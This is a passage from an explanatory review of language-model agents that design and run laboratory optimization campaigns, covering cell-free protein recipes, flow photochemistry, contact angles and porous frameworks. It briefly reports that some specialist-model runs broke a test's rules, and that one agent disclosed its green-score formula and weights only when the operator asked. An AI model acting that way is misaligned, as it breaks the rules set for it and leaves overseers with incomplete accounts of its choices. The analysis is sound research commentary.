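|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | The reagent list, with no earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Yields from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the reagents it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | The internet, a computer, the best published recipe and raw measurements |
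| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Results from round 4 |

The mixtures in these rounds add up to 28,008, about 1,500 fewer than the total of 29,527 that Smith and colleagues give.

Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that run the instruments, and GPT-5 produced a JSON file describing each plate. Smith and colleagues say they divided the work this way so that the model would concentrate on the biology and not on debugging robot programs. The schema checked the layout, controls and volumes, as well as the number of copies of each mixture and whether each reagent was available. Some designs failed these checks, so Smith and colleagues had the model produce twice as many as they needed.

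Smith and colleagues then had to choose among the designs that passed. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and criticized each design. In rounds 3 and 4 they chose without scoring, and in round 5 they graded GPT-5's reasoning against expert-written criteria. They could not tell whether the scoring helped, because some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring.

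Two of the 480 plates had basic design errors that people discovered only after the plates had run. In one, GPT-5 tried to reduce the volume of the basic buffer to make room for other reagents. The robot puts that buffer into every well first, so the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. Smith and colleagues changed the schema to block this error. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well received only glucose and ribose from the reagent list and made no protein. The plate had passed all the automatic checks, though a biochemist glancing at the recipe would probably have noticed the mistake. Smith and colleagues' error rate of under 1 per cent counts only mistakes this serious and excludes recipes that were valid but poorly chosen.

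The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39. The published recipe came from Olsen and colleagues' *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (2025), which describes tests of 1,231 formulations. Smith and colleagues took its cost and yield from that paper and did not report making it in their own laboratory, so differences between the laboratories may explain part of the gap.

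Some of the saving also seems to come from amounts that people set. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of Olsen and colleagues' recipe, which used 30 per cent lysate and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. Smith and colleagues' standard procedure used 25 per cent lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA in each well. From the costs and yields they report, a litre of the new mixture costs about $390 less, and lysate and DNA account for roughly $330 of that. The model, then, mainly found mixtures that made more protein with these smaller amounts.

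Even that contribution is hard to isolate. Costs fell and yields rose sharply in round 3, when the model gained access to the internet, a computer and Olsen and colleagues' paper, but Ginkgo's staff had also just changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the lysate. Smith and colleagues did not compare the model with a Bayesian optimizer. They tested one of their best recipes on twelve other proteins, and six were produced in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its authors are current or former employees of OpenAI and Ginkgo, which paid for the work.

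### Writing the campaign as a program

A language model can also write the code while a separate algorithm chooses the experiments. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write all the code for the design step and used it without manual corrections. An active-learning algorithm then selected the mixtures, looking for informative and varied experiments. The researchers still had to set up the problem, but La Agente Óptima (Möller and colleagues, September 2026) uses a language model for much of that as well.

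Óptima uses two language-model agents, a program that one of them writes, and several separate pieces of software. The user describes the goal in a chat. A coordinating agent interprets it and passes the building of the campaign to a specialist agent. The specialist runs in a separate model session, which keeps the details of the code out of the coordinating agent's limited working memory. The specialist consults the optimizer and the laboratory platform, writes a Python program with operating instructions, and tests the program. It also keeps notes on what worked to reuse in later campaigns.

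The program then runs the loop, passing candidates to the platform and results back to the optimizer. Neither agent is needed for an ordinary round, so the settings stay the same between rounds. Monitoring software reads the program's output and activates the coordinating agent when something needs attention. The agent can then revise the program, inform the user or propose an experiment itself. It proposed one when a campaign had time for only one more run.

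The optimizer, BO-MCP, runs as a separate service. By default it uses an existing optimization library, BayBE, but users can replace BayBE with another. Language models can call the service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for them to use outside tools, and the generated program can reach it through ordinary web requests. BO-MCP holds the campaign's variables, results and current state, so these don't depend on what an agent retains from the chat. A chemist who reads Python can also find the current limits in the campaign program.

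The service can also encode named options such as solvents by describing each chemical with numerical properties calculated from its structure, so that similar chemicals have similar numbers. Someone still has to choose the encoding, and in Óptima the specialist agent can do this. A chemist can check the choice in the code or the service's settings, but it may not appear in the chat.

BO-MCP records what the agent and the program did in each campaign, and when. It can also estimate which variables matter most to the surrogate model's predictions. For example, if the estimate shows that temperature has almost no effect on the predictions, a chemist who knows that temperature matters has a reason to look at the data again.

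Möller and colleagues connected Óptima to two physical laboratories. One, RAISE, prepares liquid mixtures and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. Its interface accepts one mixture at a time because its messages carry no identification numbers, so two results could be confused. It also checks that each result names the mixture the program requested. The other, RoboChem-Flex, runs reactions in a continuous flow of liquid. Its interface, RoBridge, allows only one active campaign and checks every request against what the installed equipment can do. A technician on site must also confirm that the right vials are in place before any chemistry starts. These checks work the same way whatever the language model has written.

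The model's share of the specification depends on what the user supplies. For the flow reactions, the operator provided files listing the available chemicals, their concentrations and the search space, and the agent turned them into seven variables. Before any of the equipment ran, the agent also wrote an example request in JSON for the operator to inspect. In other campaigns, the agent had to work out more from the user's request.

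Möller and colleagues compared Óptima with versions that lacked some of its parts. They conclude that the results support running the loop as a program with an established optimizer. They found only qualified support for a separate specialist agent, which helped mainly when the design of the campaign strongly affected the search. Óptima still uses language models heavily. One campaign on RAISE, with about 30 measurements, took 148 calls to language models, 114 of them in the specialist agent's sessions, and cost $15.45.

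## What does the model decide that the scientist left unsaid?

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and context together do not settle what the person wants done. The same request can therefore be complete in one setting and underspecified in another. For example, "Heat the plate to 60 °C" is enough in a laboratory with one plate.

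The chemist who asked for a high yield "without wasting catalyst" left much more unspecified. If there are three plausible readings of that phrase, four plausible upper temperatures and three plausible budgets, her request fits 36 different specifications, and a language model has to act on one of them.

How the model fills a gap depends on its training, its context and chance. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that fill gaps with habits probably learned from similar instructions in training, and that invent values when they could have checked the environment. The context includes uploaded files, the conversation so far and whatever the equipment reports about itself. Chance matters because language models usually sample their output, so the same request can produce a different specification the next time.

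When a scientist's instructions leave a gap, an agent can ask about it, state an assumption and go ahead, or go ahead with no sign that it noticed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these categories to classify research agents' answers. A scientist can correct a stated assumption but is unlikely to look for an unstated one.

AI agents seem to find missing constraints harder to notice than missing goals. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on deliberately incomplete tasks, a missing or ambiguous goal lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many runs stopped to ask for information. A missing or ambiguous constraint lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73.0 points. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of coding agents and found that hints about how much damage an action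 could do only weakly affected their behaviour. Neither test involved a laboratory.

### What the operator asked for

Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign shows these choices in a laboratory, because they published about half of the operator's 69 messages along with the agent's replies. The reaction uses light and a photocatalyst to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a starting material. Trifluoroacetic anhydride (TFAA) supplies the group, and a pyridine N-oxide, which the campaign's files call the oxidant, activates the TFAA.

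The operator's brief was far more detailed than a one-line goal. It included the tables of chemicals and limits, and a request that the agent explain its plan before running anything. The brief still left decisions open, some of them on purpose. For example, the operator asked for "a green metric of your choice", calculated from the proposed conditions.

| Part | What the operator stated | What the agent added |
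|---|---|---|
| Variables | The chemicals in the tables, light intensity and residence time, with everything else constant | A list of seven variables |
| Bounds | Reagent limits, light from 0 to 100%, and 2 to 90 minutes in the reactor | Five light settings in place of the continuous range |
| Objective | Yield and a green metric | The formula for the green metric |
| Weights | Yield first, green metric second | 0.8 and 0.2 |
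| Failures | Permission to stop after "5 or 6" zero yields in a row | A stop after five, and a rule for leaving out failed analyses |
| Budget | 20 experiments | Six starting experiments, then 14 from the optimizer |

### Correcting the operator's numbers

The operator had asked for any light intensity between 0 and 100 per cent, but the reactor's lamps supported only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The agent found this limit in the platform's hardware description, used the five settings and said so in its plan. The campaign lost nothing by this decision, since no other setting was available.

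A similar correction went wrong soon afterwards. The NMR instrument measures the yield from a peak in the product's magnetic-resonance spectrum. The first run failed because the instrument rejected the acquisition time of 1.64 seconds in the operator's table, so the agent changed it to 1.6, the nearest value the instrument would accept. But neither the table nor the agent's request had named the type of measurement, so the instrument had defaulted to detecting hydrogen, while the product's peak comes from fluorine. The operator noticed, added the missing line to the table and told the agent to restore 1.64, which was right for a fluorine measurement.

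In both cases the agent replaced a number that the equipment rejected with one it accepted. With the lamps, that number was the only problem, but the NMR instrument rejected its number because the operator had left something out. The agent had mentioned that the default might need checking, but only after the operator asked how the analysis worked.

The list of variables also limited how green the campaign could become. The seven variables did not include the concentration of the starting material, which stayed at 100 millimolar, so every experiment used the same amount of reaction solvent. At the agent's best conditions, that solvent made up more than 90 per cent of the material in the reaction.

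### The green score

The agent calculated its green score from the settings of an experiment, without using the result. It measured reagents in equivalents, meaning molecules of reagent per molecule of starting material. For a catalyst loading $c$, an amount of TFAA $a$, an amount of oxidant $o$, a light intensity $L$ in per cent and a residence time $t$ in minutes, there are four penalties:

$$p_1 = \frac{c - 0.001}{0.003}, \quad p_2 = \frac{a - 0.9}{2.6}, \quad p_3 = \frac{o - 0.9}{2.1}, \quad p_4 = \frac{L}{100} \cdot \frac{t - 2}{88}$$

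Each penalty is 0 at the lowest permitted setting and 1 at the highest. The score is 100 minus the average penalty in per cent:

$$G = 100\left(1 - \frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4}{4}\right)$$

Experiment 21 used 0.00189 equivalents of catalyst, 1.997 of TFAA and 1.392 of oxidant, with half light for 14.17 minutes. Its penalties were 0.297, 0.422, 0.234 and 0.069, which average 0.256 and give a score of 74.4.

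The four penalties have equal weights, but the amounts of material they penalize are very different. Going from the lowest to the highest loading of the best ruthenium catalyst adds about 0.15 milligrams to an experiment and lowers the score by 25 points, the same drop as for TFAA, where the full range is about 36 milligrams. A chemist might defend the equal weights because ruthenium is scarce, but the agent's published plan gives no reason for them.

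The score also depended on the operator's bounds. If the upper limit for TFAA had been 5 equivalents instead of 3.5, the same recipe in experiment 21 would have scored 78.3. People usually set such a limit to decide how far to explore, and would not expect it to change how green a recipe looks.

Because the formula ignores yield, a reaction that makes no product can still score well. Experiment 20 gave no detectable product and scored 86.2, higher than either of the campaign's two best conditions. The agent wrote that its score was not a standard measure of material efficiency, because the platform does not report the mass of product. But that mass can be calculated from the yield and the amount of starting material, as Möller and colleagues later did. The operator had asked for a metric based on the proposed conditions, though, and leaving out the yield is a reasonable reading of that request.

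The later calculations allow a comparison of three definitions of green. The last column shows the best experiment from a separate campaign on the same reaction and platform, in which a person set up the Bayesian optimization.

| Measure | Experiment 17 | Experiment 21 | Best of the person-directed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 48.5% | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Agent's green score (higher is greener) | 82.5 | 74.4 | At most about 57 |
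| Product as a share of reactant mass (higher is greener) | 18.0% | 19.6% | 15.3% |
| Kilograms of reactants and solvent per kilogram of product (lower is greener) | 67.6 | 56.3 | 49.0 |

Each definition gives a different best result. Experiment 17, which used the least reagent, ranks first by the agent's score. Experiment 21 ranks first when the product is divided by the mass of reactants. When solvent is also counted, the ranking depends almost entirely on yield, and the person-directed campaign ranks first.

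### A weight that nobody stated

Experiment 17 is greener than experiment 21 by the agent's score, but its yield is lower, so choosing between them requires a weight. The simplest way to combine two objectives is a weighted sum. If yield has weight $w$ and the green score has weight $1 - w$, the two experiments tie when

$$48.5w + 82.5(1 - w) = 58.8w + 74.4(1 - w)$$

This gives $w = 8.1/18.4$, or about 0.44. Experiment 17 ranks higher below that weight, and experiment 21 above it. If the operator had asked only for good yields under greener conditions, the request would not have specified whether the weight should be above or below 0.44.

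The operator did say that yield came first, which suggests a weight above 0.5 and settles this pair in favour of experiment 21, but it doesn't settle every pair. Experiment 14 had a yield of 32.7 per cent and a green score of 97.3, while experiment 16 had 36.6 per cent and 86.4. These tie at a yield weight of about 0.74, so experiment 14 ranks higher at 0.6 and experiment 16 at 0.8, although both weights put yield first.

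The agent chose 0.8 for yield and 0.2 for the green score, and it multiplied the objectives instead of adding them:

$$D = \left(\frac{\text{yield}}{100}\right)^{0.8} \left(\frac{G}{100}\right)^{0.2}$$

Multiplying gives experiment 17 a score of 0.54 and experiment 21 a score of 0.62. It also lowers the yield weight at which they tie from 0.44 to about 0.35. At a weight of 0.4, adding therefore favors experiment 17 and multiplying favors experiment 21, yet few people who ask for greener conditions have an opinion on which formula to use.

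The weights also affect which experiments the optimizer proposes. The first nine experiments after the six starting ones all used the lowest permitted catalyst loading. When the operator dropped the green score after experiment 20, the optimizer's next proposal raised the catalyst by 51 per cent and the TFAA by 24 per cent, and the yield rose to 58.8 per cent from a previous best of 48.5. The agent suggested that the combined objective had kept the reaction short of catalyst, TFAA or both.

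That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The best of the starting experiments had also used the minimum loadings, so an optimizer maximizing only yield might have started with the same loadings. Both amounts changed at once, and the difference is based on one accepted measurement of each condition. The next two accepted experiments gave 52.3 and 31.8 per cent.

### What counts as a failure, and when to stop

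The operator had described one kind of bad result, a long run of zero yields. The campaign also produced several spectra with a product peak broader than 0.2 parts per million. That limit was the platform's default, and neither the operator nor the agent had set it. The agent's program left these results out, paused the campaign and waited for the operator to decide what to do.

Experiment 17 first gave a rejected reading of 25.0 per cent, but when the operator asked for a repeat, it gave an accepted yield of 48.5 per cent. Experiment 19 gave rejected readings of 27.0 and 25.7 per cent. The agent advised against a third attempt, but the operator asked for one anyway, and it gave 45.1 per cent. The two accepted yields were the best of the first 20 experiments. If the program had accepted the first readings, the optimizer would have treated its most promising region as mediocre. In Óptima's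 contact-angle campaign, an early version of the program made a related mistake by recording failed measurements as bad results.

A later failure had to be resolved by someone who knew the state of the robot. During the yield-only phase, one analysis crashed. The agent classified the failure as unsafe to repeat, but the operator overruled it. The repeat succeeded, but three of the next four experiments gave a yield of zero. The zeros passed the automatic checks, and the program sent them to the optimizer as real results. A technician said to discard everything from the crash onwards, and the agent rebuilt the campaign from the 21 earlier results. The name of the robot's next campaign refers to refilled stocks, which suggests that some of the bottles had run low.

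The stopping rule also changed during the campaign. The operator originally budgeted 20 experiments. When asked how many to add, the agent recommended five, then up to eight after the operator mentioned having the robot until the next morning. The campaign ended short of that number, after the agent lost contact with the robot's control software and the operator told it to stop checking.

In a purely computational campaign on phosphine ligands (molecules that tune a metal catalyst), the agent itself proposed stopping once the combined measure of progress improved by less than about 1 per cent and no new ligand came close to the target. It recommended ten more calculations, but the operator asked for 20. Those 20 yielded several new trade-offs between the objectives but accounted for only about 7 per cent of the progress measure. Neither ten nor 20 was wrong, because nobody had said how much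 a small improvement was worth.

### A search that began with 360 molecules

A starting rule can determine which candidates the optimizer considers. Möller and colleagues had the agent search by computer for light-emitting molecules for organic lasers. The task mirrored the earlier search in *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), in which robots at several sites made and tested such molecules. Each molecule has a central core, a bridge on either side of it and a cap at each end. The published catalogues list 42 caps, 68 bridges and 162 cores, which makes 462,672 combinations.

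The campaign began with 360 molecules, about one in 1,300 of the total, chosen by a small-fragment-first strategy. After 16 successful calculations, the agent expanded the list to 2,592, still 0.6 per cent of the total. It ranked the remaining fragments by how much they differed in size, composition and other properties from those in the best molecules so far. If it then added the most similar ones, as the description implies, the first 360 molecules also influenced the larger list. The campaign ended with 38 successful calculations.

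Möller and colleagues do not say who set the small-fragment-first rule. They credit the agent with formulating the problem and carrying out the expansion, but they also write that the operator kept strategic control over the budget and over expanding the search space, so the rule could have come from either. Small molecules need less computation, but starting with them means that the campaign gives little information about molecules built from large fragments.

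### Would a person have chosen better?

One argument for leaving such choices to the agent is that its campaign raised the best yield from 30.0 per cent in the starting experiments to 58.8 per cent after 23 experiments in total. The person-directed campaign reached 63.9 per cent for the same spending on materials, and 70.9 per cent after 50 experiments.

The agent's campaign cost €203, compared with €233 for the person-directed one. Materials accounted for €98 and language-model fees for €101. The calculation excludes the operator's time, which nobody measured, although the campaign included a good deal of supervision. Möller and colleagues warn that the two campaigns differed in search space, starting experiments and length, and that a single pair of campaigns cannot show which strategy searches better.

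The comparison also gives little evidence about the agent's objective. From the published conditions, I calculate that the person-directed campaign's best experiment would score at least 0.64 on the agent's combined formula, compared with 0.62 for experiment 21. So the green score can't fully explain why the agent's campaign missed the higher-scoring experiment.

A better argument is that people make unstated choices too. The operator's table did not name the type of NMR measurement, so the instrument used its default. When Möller and colleagues compared the two campaigns, they had to decide whether to count solvent. That decision determines which campaign found the greener conditions, so they published both answers.

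The remaining difference is that someone who asks an agent for a green metric may not realize that the request also requires a weight, a way of combining the objectives and a scale for each penalty, whereas a person who writes 0.8 into a file knows the value is there. When the operator asked, though, the agent explained its formula more fully than many colleagues would.

Möller and colleagues also argue that the green score closely matches the scaling and weighting that operators had designed for earlier, unrelated campaigns, and conclude that the agent reached a comparable objective independently. They cite a 2026 preprint on upgrading waste polymers, which shares two authors with their paper, but do not show the two formulas side by side. The simplest way to build a score is to scale each quantity to its range and weight them all equally, so a resemblance would not be surprising. Even a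 close match would show only that the agent had followed a convention. Whether the convention suited this reaction depends on why the operator wanted greener conditions, and the brief did not give the reason.

The plan the agent presented before the campaign disclosed only some of its choices. It named the four quantities in the green score and described the objective as dominated by yield, but gave no formula or weights. In the published conversation, the numbers first appear when the operator asks what the optimizer is really maximizing, after the campaign already had 16 accepted results. The formula was in the program's code by then.

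Möller and colleagues built the system, ran the campaign and judged the agent's choices themselves. Their operator also knew the platform well enough to notice a hydrogen measurement instead of a fluorine one, and thought to ask about the scoring. A scientist who turned to an agent because they lacked that expertise might have done neither.

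## What does stating the goal in prose make possible?

A scientist who cannot write a specification may accept a model's unstated choices because the alternative is no campaign. Prose goals may also help when an aim is hard to express as a formula, when a specification turns out to be wrong, or when scientists change their minds. Most of the evidence comes from Óptima, the system Möller and colleagues built, whose campaigns include examples of each.

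### Setting up without a specialist

An agent can do a lot of preparation from a short request. In Möller and colleagues' search for laser molecules, the agent received catalogues of caps, bridges and cores and used their reactive halogen atoms to work out the rule for joining them. Previously, an expert had to identify this rule, write a script and inspect the resulting structures by hand. The agent's method reproduced the connections in all 1,129 known molecules the researchers supplied as a check.

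Möller and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which agents designed their own campaigns, with 60 evaluations each. One of the two problems was to find the best conditions in a hidden table of 1,728 measured reaction yields. Agents that used the existing optimization service reached a yield of 90 per cent in all nine runs, while agents that had to build their own optimizer reached it in only one of three. When the researchers tried eight language models as the specialist that writes the campaign program, the average best yield ranged from 73 to 100 per cent, and some runs broke the test's rules. A scientist who depends on the agent because she can't judge a campaign's design may not notice if the one she receives is poor.

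Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, also have agents prepare the laboratory. Their system starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the room, device identifiers and any existing control software. It builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, develops any missing robot skills in simulation, and refines them on the real robot. In one test it made cadmium sulfide quantum dots (tiny fluorescent crystals) in a 96-well plate, using 236 commands to a pipetting robot and 19 stages in which a robotic arm moved the plate between instruments.

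A person still provided the initial information and approved the plan, and an expert supervised the group's separate work in flow chemistry. The plate tested a fixed grid of 48 combinations of acidity and ingredient ratios, so it shows that the system can carry out a requested experiment but gives little evidence about whether it can choose the next one. The brightest wells were at pH 10, the highest value on the grid, so a second plate would probably have needed different limits.

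The builders of both systems also ran these tests. How well a scientist without their knowledge would do remains an open question.

### Goals that resist a formula

Some aims are easy to state in words but hard to express as a number. In one of Möller and colleagues' computational campaigns, the operator asked for metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals in which organic struts connect metal-containing nodes) with pores of a suitable size for separating xenon from krypton and the largest possible total pore volume.

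The agent turned "suitable" into a score $S$. It is 1 when the narrowest passage through the pores is between 3.6 and 7.0 ångströms wide, and it falls outside that range. A framework also loses points if its largest cavity is wider than 12 ångströms. The agent then combined this score with the pore volume $V$, in cubic centimetres per gram:

$$D = S^{0.6}\left(\frac{V}{10}\right)^{0.4}$$

A framework with a score of 0.92 and a volume of 2.02 gets 0.50 overall, while another with a volume of 5.03 but a score of 0.005 gets 0.03.

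The optimizer still needed a formula, but the operator did not have to write it. As with the green score in the flow-chemistry campaign, the formula includes weights that nobody requested. It is also a rough substitute for the real aim, because it describes the shape of the pores and not how much gas they take up. Möller and colleagues warn that a real search for materials would need simulations or measurements of gas uptake.

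An agent can also apply a criterion that no one wrote down. The search for laser molecules had three objectives, including brightness, and the software kept every molecule that no other molecule matched or beat on all three. One of these was rigid but almost dark, which makes it useless in a laser. When the operator asked about the most promising candidates, the agent set this one aside as impractical. A chemist would have done the same, and could have specified a minimum brightness if she had foreseen the problem.

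### The contact-angle campaign

In Möller and colleagues' campaign on the RAISE robot, an agent repaired a badly posed problem in a physical laboratory. The operator wanted a mixture of water, ethanol and the surfactant sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS) with a contact angle of 65°, and would accept 64° to 66°. A lower contact angle means that the droplet spreads more. The agent was to proceed in small steps and get the operator's approval for each.

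| Stage | Ethanol allowed | New attempts | Failures entered as 180° | Best angle by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 0–60% | 14 | 1 | 70.3° |
| Corrected limit | 0–50% | 7 | 2 | 68.6° |
| Restart without false results | 0–50% | 5 | 0 | 68.1° |
| One final mixture | 50% | 1 | 0 | 67.8° |

The agent began with a literature search. An earlier study on the same robot had found that SDS alone stops lowering the angle at about 70 to 72°, and that adding ethanol lowers it further. The agent chose two starting mixtures, one without ethanol and one with 15 per cent, which gave 71.4° and 72.7°. The optimizer's first two proposals lowered the best angle to 70.3°.

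The operator then approved ten more runs. For one of them, the optimizer proposed 60 per cent ethanol with 1 per cent SDS, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The agent's program recorded an angle of 180°, the theoretical value for a liquid that does not wet the surface at all. The two starting mixtures had been 6.4° and 7.7° from the target, whereas this false result was 115° away. The optimizer's eight later proposals all stayed below 20 per cent ethanol, and none improved on 70.3°.

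The operator then mentioned a limit missing from the original brief. The robot was mixing two stock solutions and could guarantee a mixture only up to half the concentration of each, or 50 per cent ethanol. The agent lowered the ethanol limit and started a new campaign with the 13 real measurements, leaving out the false one. The optimizer reached 68.6° within two runs, at 32 per cent ethanol.

Two of the next five runs returned no angle. Their mixtures were 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best mixture so far. An experimentalist found that the backlight had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the image software could not trace the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent, and its program entered 180° for both mixtures.

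The agent reviewed the results and identified these entries as the problem. The limits should exclude a mixture that the robot cannot make, but a failed measurement gives no information about the mixture. The agent proposed a third campaign with the 18 real measurements, in which the program would retry a failed measurement up to twice before leaving it out. The operator agreed, and five more runs lowered the best angle to 68.1°. No measurement failed in those runs, so the retry rule was not used.

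With time for one more measurement, the agent chose the mixture without the optimizer, using the maximum of 50 per cent ethanol and the SDS level of the best mixture so far. The angle was 67.8°. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these two ingredients. It recommended repeating the best mixture and, if the angle stayed near 67 or 68°, adding a third ingredient or changing the surfactant.

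Möller and colleagues describe this conclusion as correct, but it depends on a single measurement. The final result was only 1.8° above the acceptable range, which is less than the 2.2° spread among the robot's three measurements of one SDS mixture during the session (73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°). The agent did not use these repeats in its analysis, though its advice to repeat the best mixture was sound.

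The spread also makes it hard to attribute the improvement from 68.6° to 68.1° to the last repair. The evidence for the first repair is stronger, because the optimizer moved from below 20 per cent ethanol to above 30 per cent almost immediately after the false result was removed and the limit was corrected.

### Who made the mistakes?

The agent deserves only partial credit for the repair, because its own program had entered the 180° results. A competent person would probably have avoided that mistake. Wakabayashi and Otsuka's advice on failed runs covers both cases. Even their floor padding would have entered the worst angle measured, which was much closer to the others than 180° was.

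In the case of the wrong ethanol limit, the operator knew about the stock solutions but mentioned them only after the robot had refused a mixture. A written specification filled in by the same person might have had the same gap. The operator and the agent also shared the repairs. The operator supplied the missing limit and approved each new campaign, while the agent diagnosed the false results.

The agent made a similar mistake in a computational campaign on cobalt catalysts. Eight of the 14 candidates failed, and its program gave each of them a large penalty on every objective. Seven had failed because the calculation of the molecule's shape did not converge, which is little evidence of how good the catalyst is. Eight of the optimizer's ten proposals then came from the only family of molecules that had produced a success. The agent later explained that the failures were computational and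 recommended better starting structures, but by then the penalties had influenced the search.

An agent may also have no way to notice a fault in its calculations. Möller and colleagues asked Óptima to search 1,512 molecules for ones in which two excited states are in the reverse of their usual order, making the energy gap between them negative. The campaign used a calculation that needs little computing but leaves out the effect responsible for the reversal. All 39 successful calculations gave positive gaps, the lowest 0.223 electronvolts, while the published values for the best molecules were near −0.34. The calculation ranked the molecules well, but measuring its error required the published values, which the researchers had hidden from the agent.

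### Rebuilding a search space

In the search for metal-organic frameworks, the operator's description of the candidates caused the problem. The brief defined each candidate as a topology (the pattern in which the nodes connect), a node and an edge (the strut between nodes). The agent dropped two of the nine requested topologies because they needed more than one kind of node. It then gave the optimizer three independent variables, with seven topologies, 40 nodes and 10 edges to choose from, or 2,800 combinations.

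Most of these combinations were impossible to build. A node with four connection points, for example, does not fit a topology in which every node has six neighbours. Only 42 of the 280 topology-node pairs fitted together, which left 420 buildable combinations, 15 per cent of the total.

Half of the first 30 evaluations went to combinations that could not be built, and the program scored them as zero. In this case the false scores helped the optimizer find buildable candidates, which made up 14 of the 21 it chose but only one of the nine starting candidates. But the best score had not improved since the 12th evaluation, and the operator asked whether it made sense to continue.

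The agent advised against continuing the campaign unchanged. It reported the proportion of wasted evaluations and offered three options. The operator chose the one it recommended, a new campaign limited to buildable combinations. The agent replaced the three variables with a single list of 109 buildable frameworks and carried over the 15 successful results. All 50 new evaluations succeeded, but the best combined score rose only about 3 per cent, from 0.487 to 0.502. The number of frameworks that no other framework beat on both objectives rose from 7 to 12.

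Möller and colleagues attribute the small gain to the chemistry. Longer edges increase both pore volume and passage width, so adding volume soon makes the passages too wide. That explanation holds within one topology, and all 109 frameworks had the same simple cubic one.

The agent kept to the cubic topology because all 15 successes had it. But all 15 failures were mismatched pairs, so the first campaign never evaluated a buildable framework with any of the other six topologies, which account for 360 of the 420 buildable combinations. Each evaluation took about 3.7 seconds, so the program could have scored all 420 in less than half an hour without an optimizer.

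The original fault was also avoidable. The agent's script had matched nodes to topologies before the first evaluation, so it already had the information needed to exclude the impossible pairs with a constraint.

### Why the optimizer cannot do this by itself

An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would not have detected a problem with the three variables or the 180° entries. It scores only experiments inside the parameter space $X$, and no step in the loop compares $X$ with another space. Its surrogate model also can't distinguish a measured angle from one a program made up. The optimizer can learn to avoid a bad region, as it did with the impossible frameworks, but it can't detect that someone chose the wrong variables.

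Adding a language model does not change this unless the model can revise the specification. In Yoon and Li's system, STaSBO, a language model reviews the progress of the search, plans what to try next, and changes the kernel and acquisition function to suit the plan. STaSBO had the best average rank among 12 methods on both mathematical and applied test problems. But its optimizer still searches the original parameter space, so the system would not correct a parameter limit that was set wrongly.

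Some methods adjust the search by a fixed rule. TuRBO, which Yoon and Li used for comparison, searches a region around promising results, expanding it when the results improve and shrinking it when they don't. This concentrates the search within the limits a person has set but does not change those limits.

Other rules can move the bounds. In the computing example, the researchers who doubled a bound by hand could have written a program to do it, but they would still have had to decide what should trigger the change, how far to move the bound, and where to stop. In the contact-angle campaign, the angle fell as the ethanol content rose, so such a rule might well have raised the ethanol limit again, past what the robot could make.

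The similarity rule that expanded the search for laser molecules ran without further judgement, but it depended on several earlier decisions, including which properties define similarity, how many fragments to add and when to add them. The search still could not go beyond the published catalogues.

A rule of this kind can add more of something already listed, but it cannot introduce a new kind of variable. The agent proposed one when it recommended a third ingredient for the contact-angle mixture. The session ended before anyone could try it, so there is no evidence that it would have worked.

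### Changing the aim partway

Scientists also change their goals as results come in. The operator of the flow-chemistry campaign used a few sentences to tell the agent to drop the green score and allow three retries for failed NMR analyses. The agent wrote a new program with yield as the only objective, loaded the 20 accepted results and left out the failed analyses. It tested the program without contacting the robot and waited for the operator's confirmation.

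A person with an ordinary optimizer could have done the same by changing the objective and reloading the results, so the benefit is convenience. Möller and colleagues point out that the researcher would otherwise have to stop the campaign, save its state and rebuild it by hand. For a chemist who can't program, that could mean waiting for someone who can.

Earlier results can be reused only if they include the measurements needed for the new goal. Here they did, because every experiment had a measured yield. If the operator had asked for a purer product, the old results would have helped only to the extent that the stored spectra showed the impurities.

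Results collected for an earlier goal also reflect that goal. The optimizer had chosen 14 of the 20 experiments using a score that favoured small amounts of catalyst and reagent, so it had less information about larger amounts. The yield-only phase had just three accepted experiments, too few to tell whether running a new set of starting experiments would have been a better use of the robot's time.

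Changing the variables has its own drawbacks. When Smith and colleagues added reagents during the GPT-5 campaign, the earlier results remained usable because the old mixtures contained none of the new reagents. But those results gave no information about what the new reagents would do, so the model had to rely on its background knowledge or further experiments.

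## Does the model search the space well and learn from its results?

Restating a goal in a sentence helps little if the model chooses poor experiments. A model might propose much the same experiments regardless of the results, or keep to recipes common in the literature and leave most of the parameter space unexplored. Qin and colleagues' agent clearly learned from its measurements in the dye campaigns, but that problem had only three free variables, and the evidence from larger searches is less encouraging.

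### Feeding an agent false results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave an agent wrong results to test whether it was using its results. Their main task came from CRISPR screens, in which biologists switch off genes one at a time to see which ones change a property of a cell, such as how much of an immune signal it makes. Each of the five datasets covers more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 are hits, meaning genes with a strong effect. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. After each round, software looked up the measured results and added them to the prompt.

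The agent was an existing system, BioDiscoveryAgent, without its search tools. In the altered version, the software gave each tested gene the result of some other gene. The agent still saw realistic numbers, but they were unrelated to the genes they were assigned to. If it had been learning from the results, it should have found fewer hits in this version.

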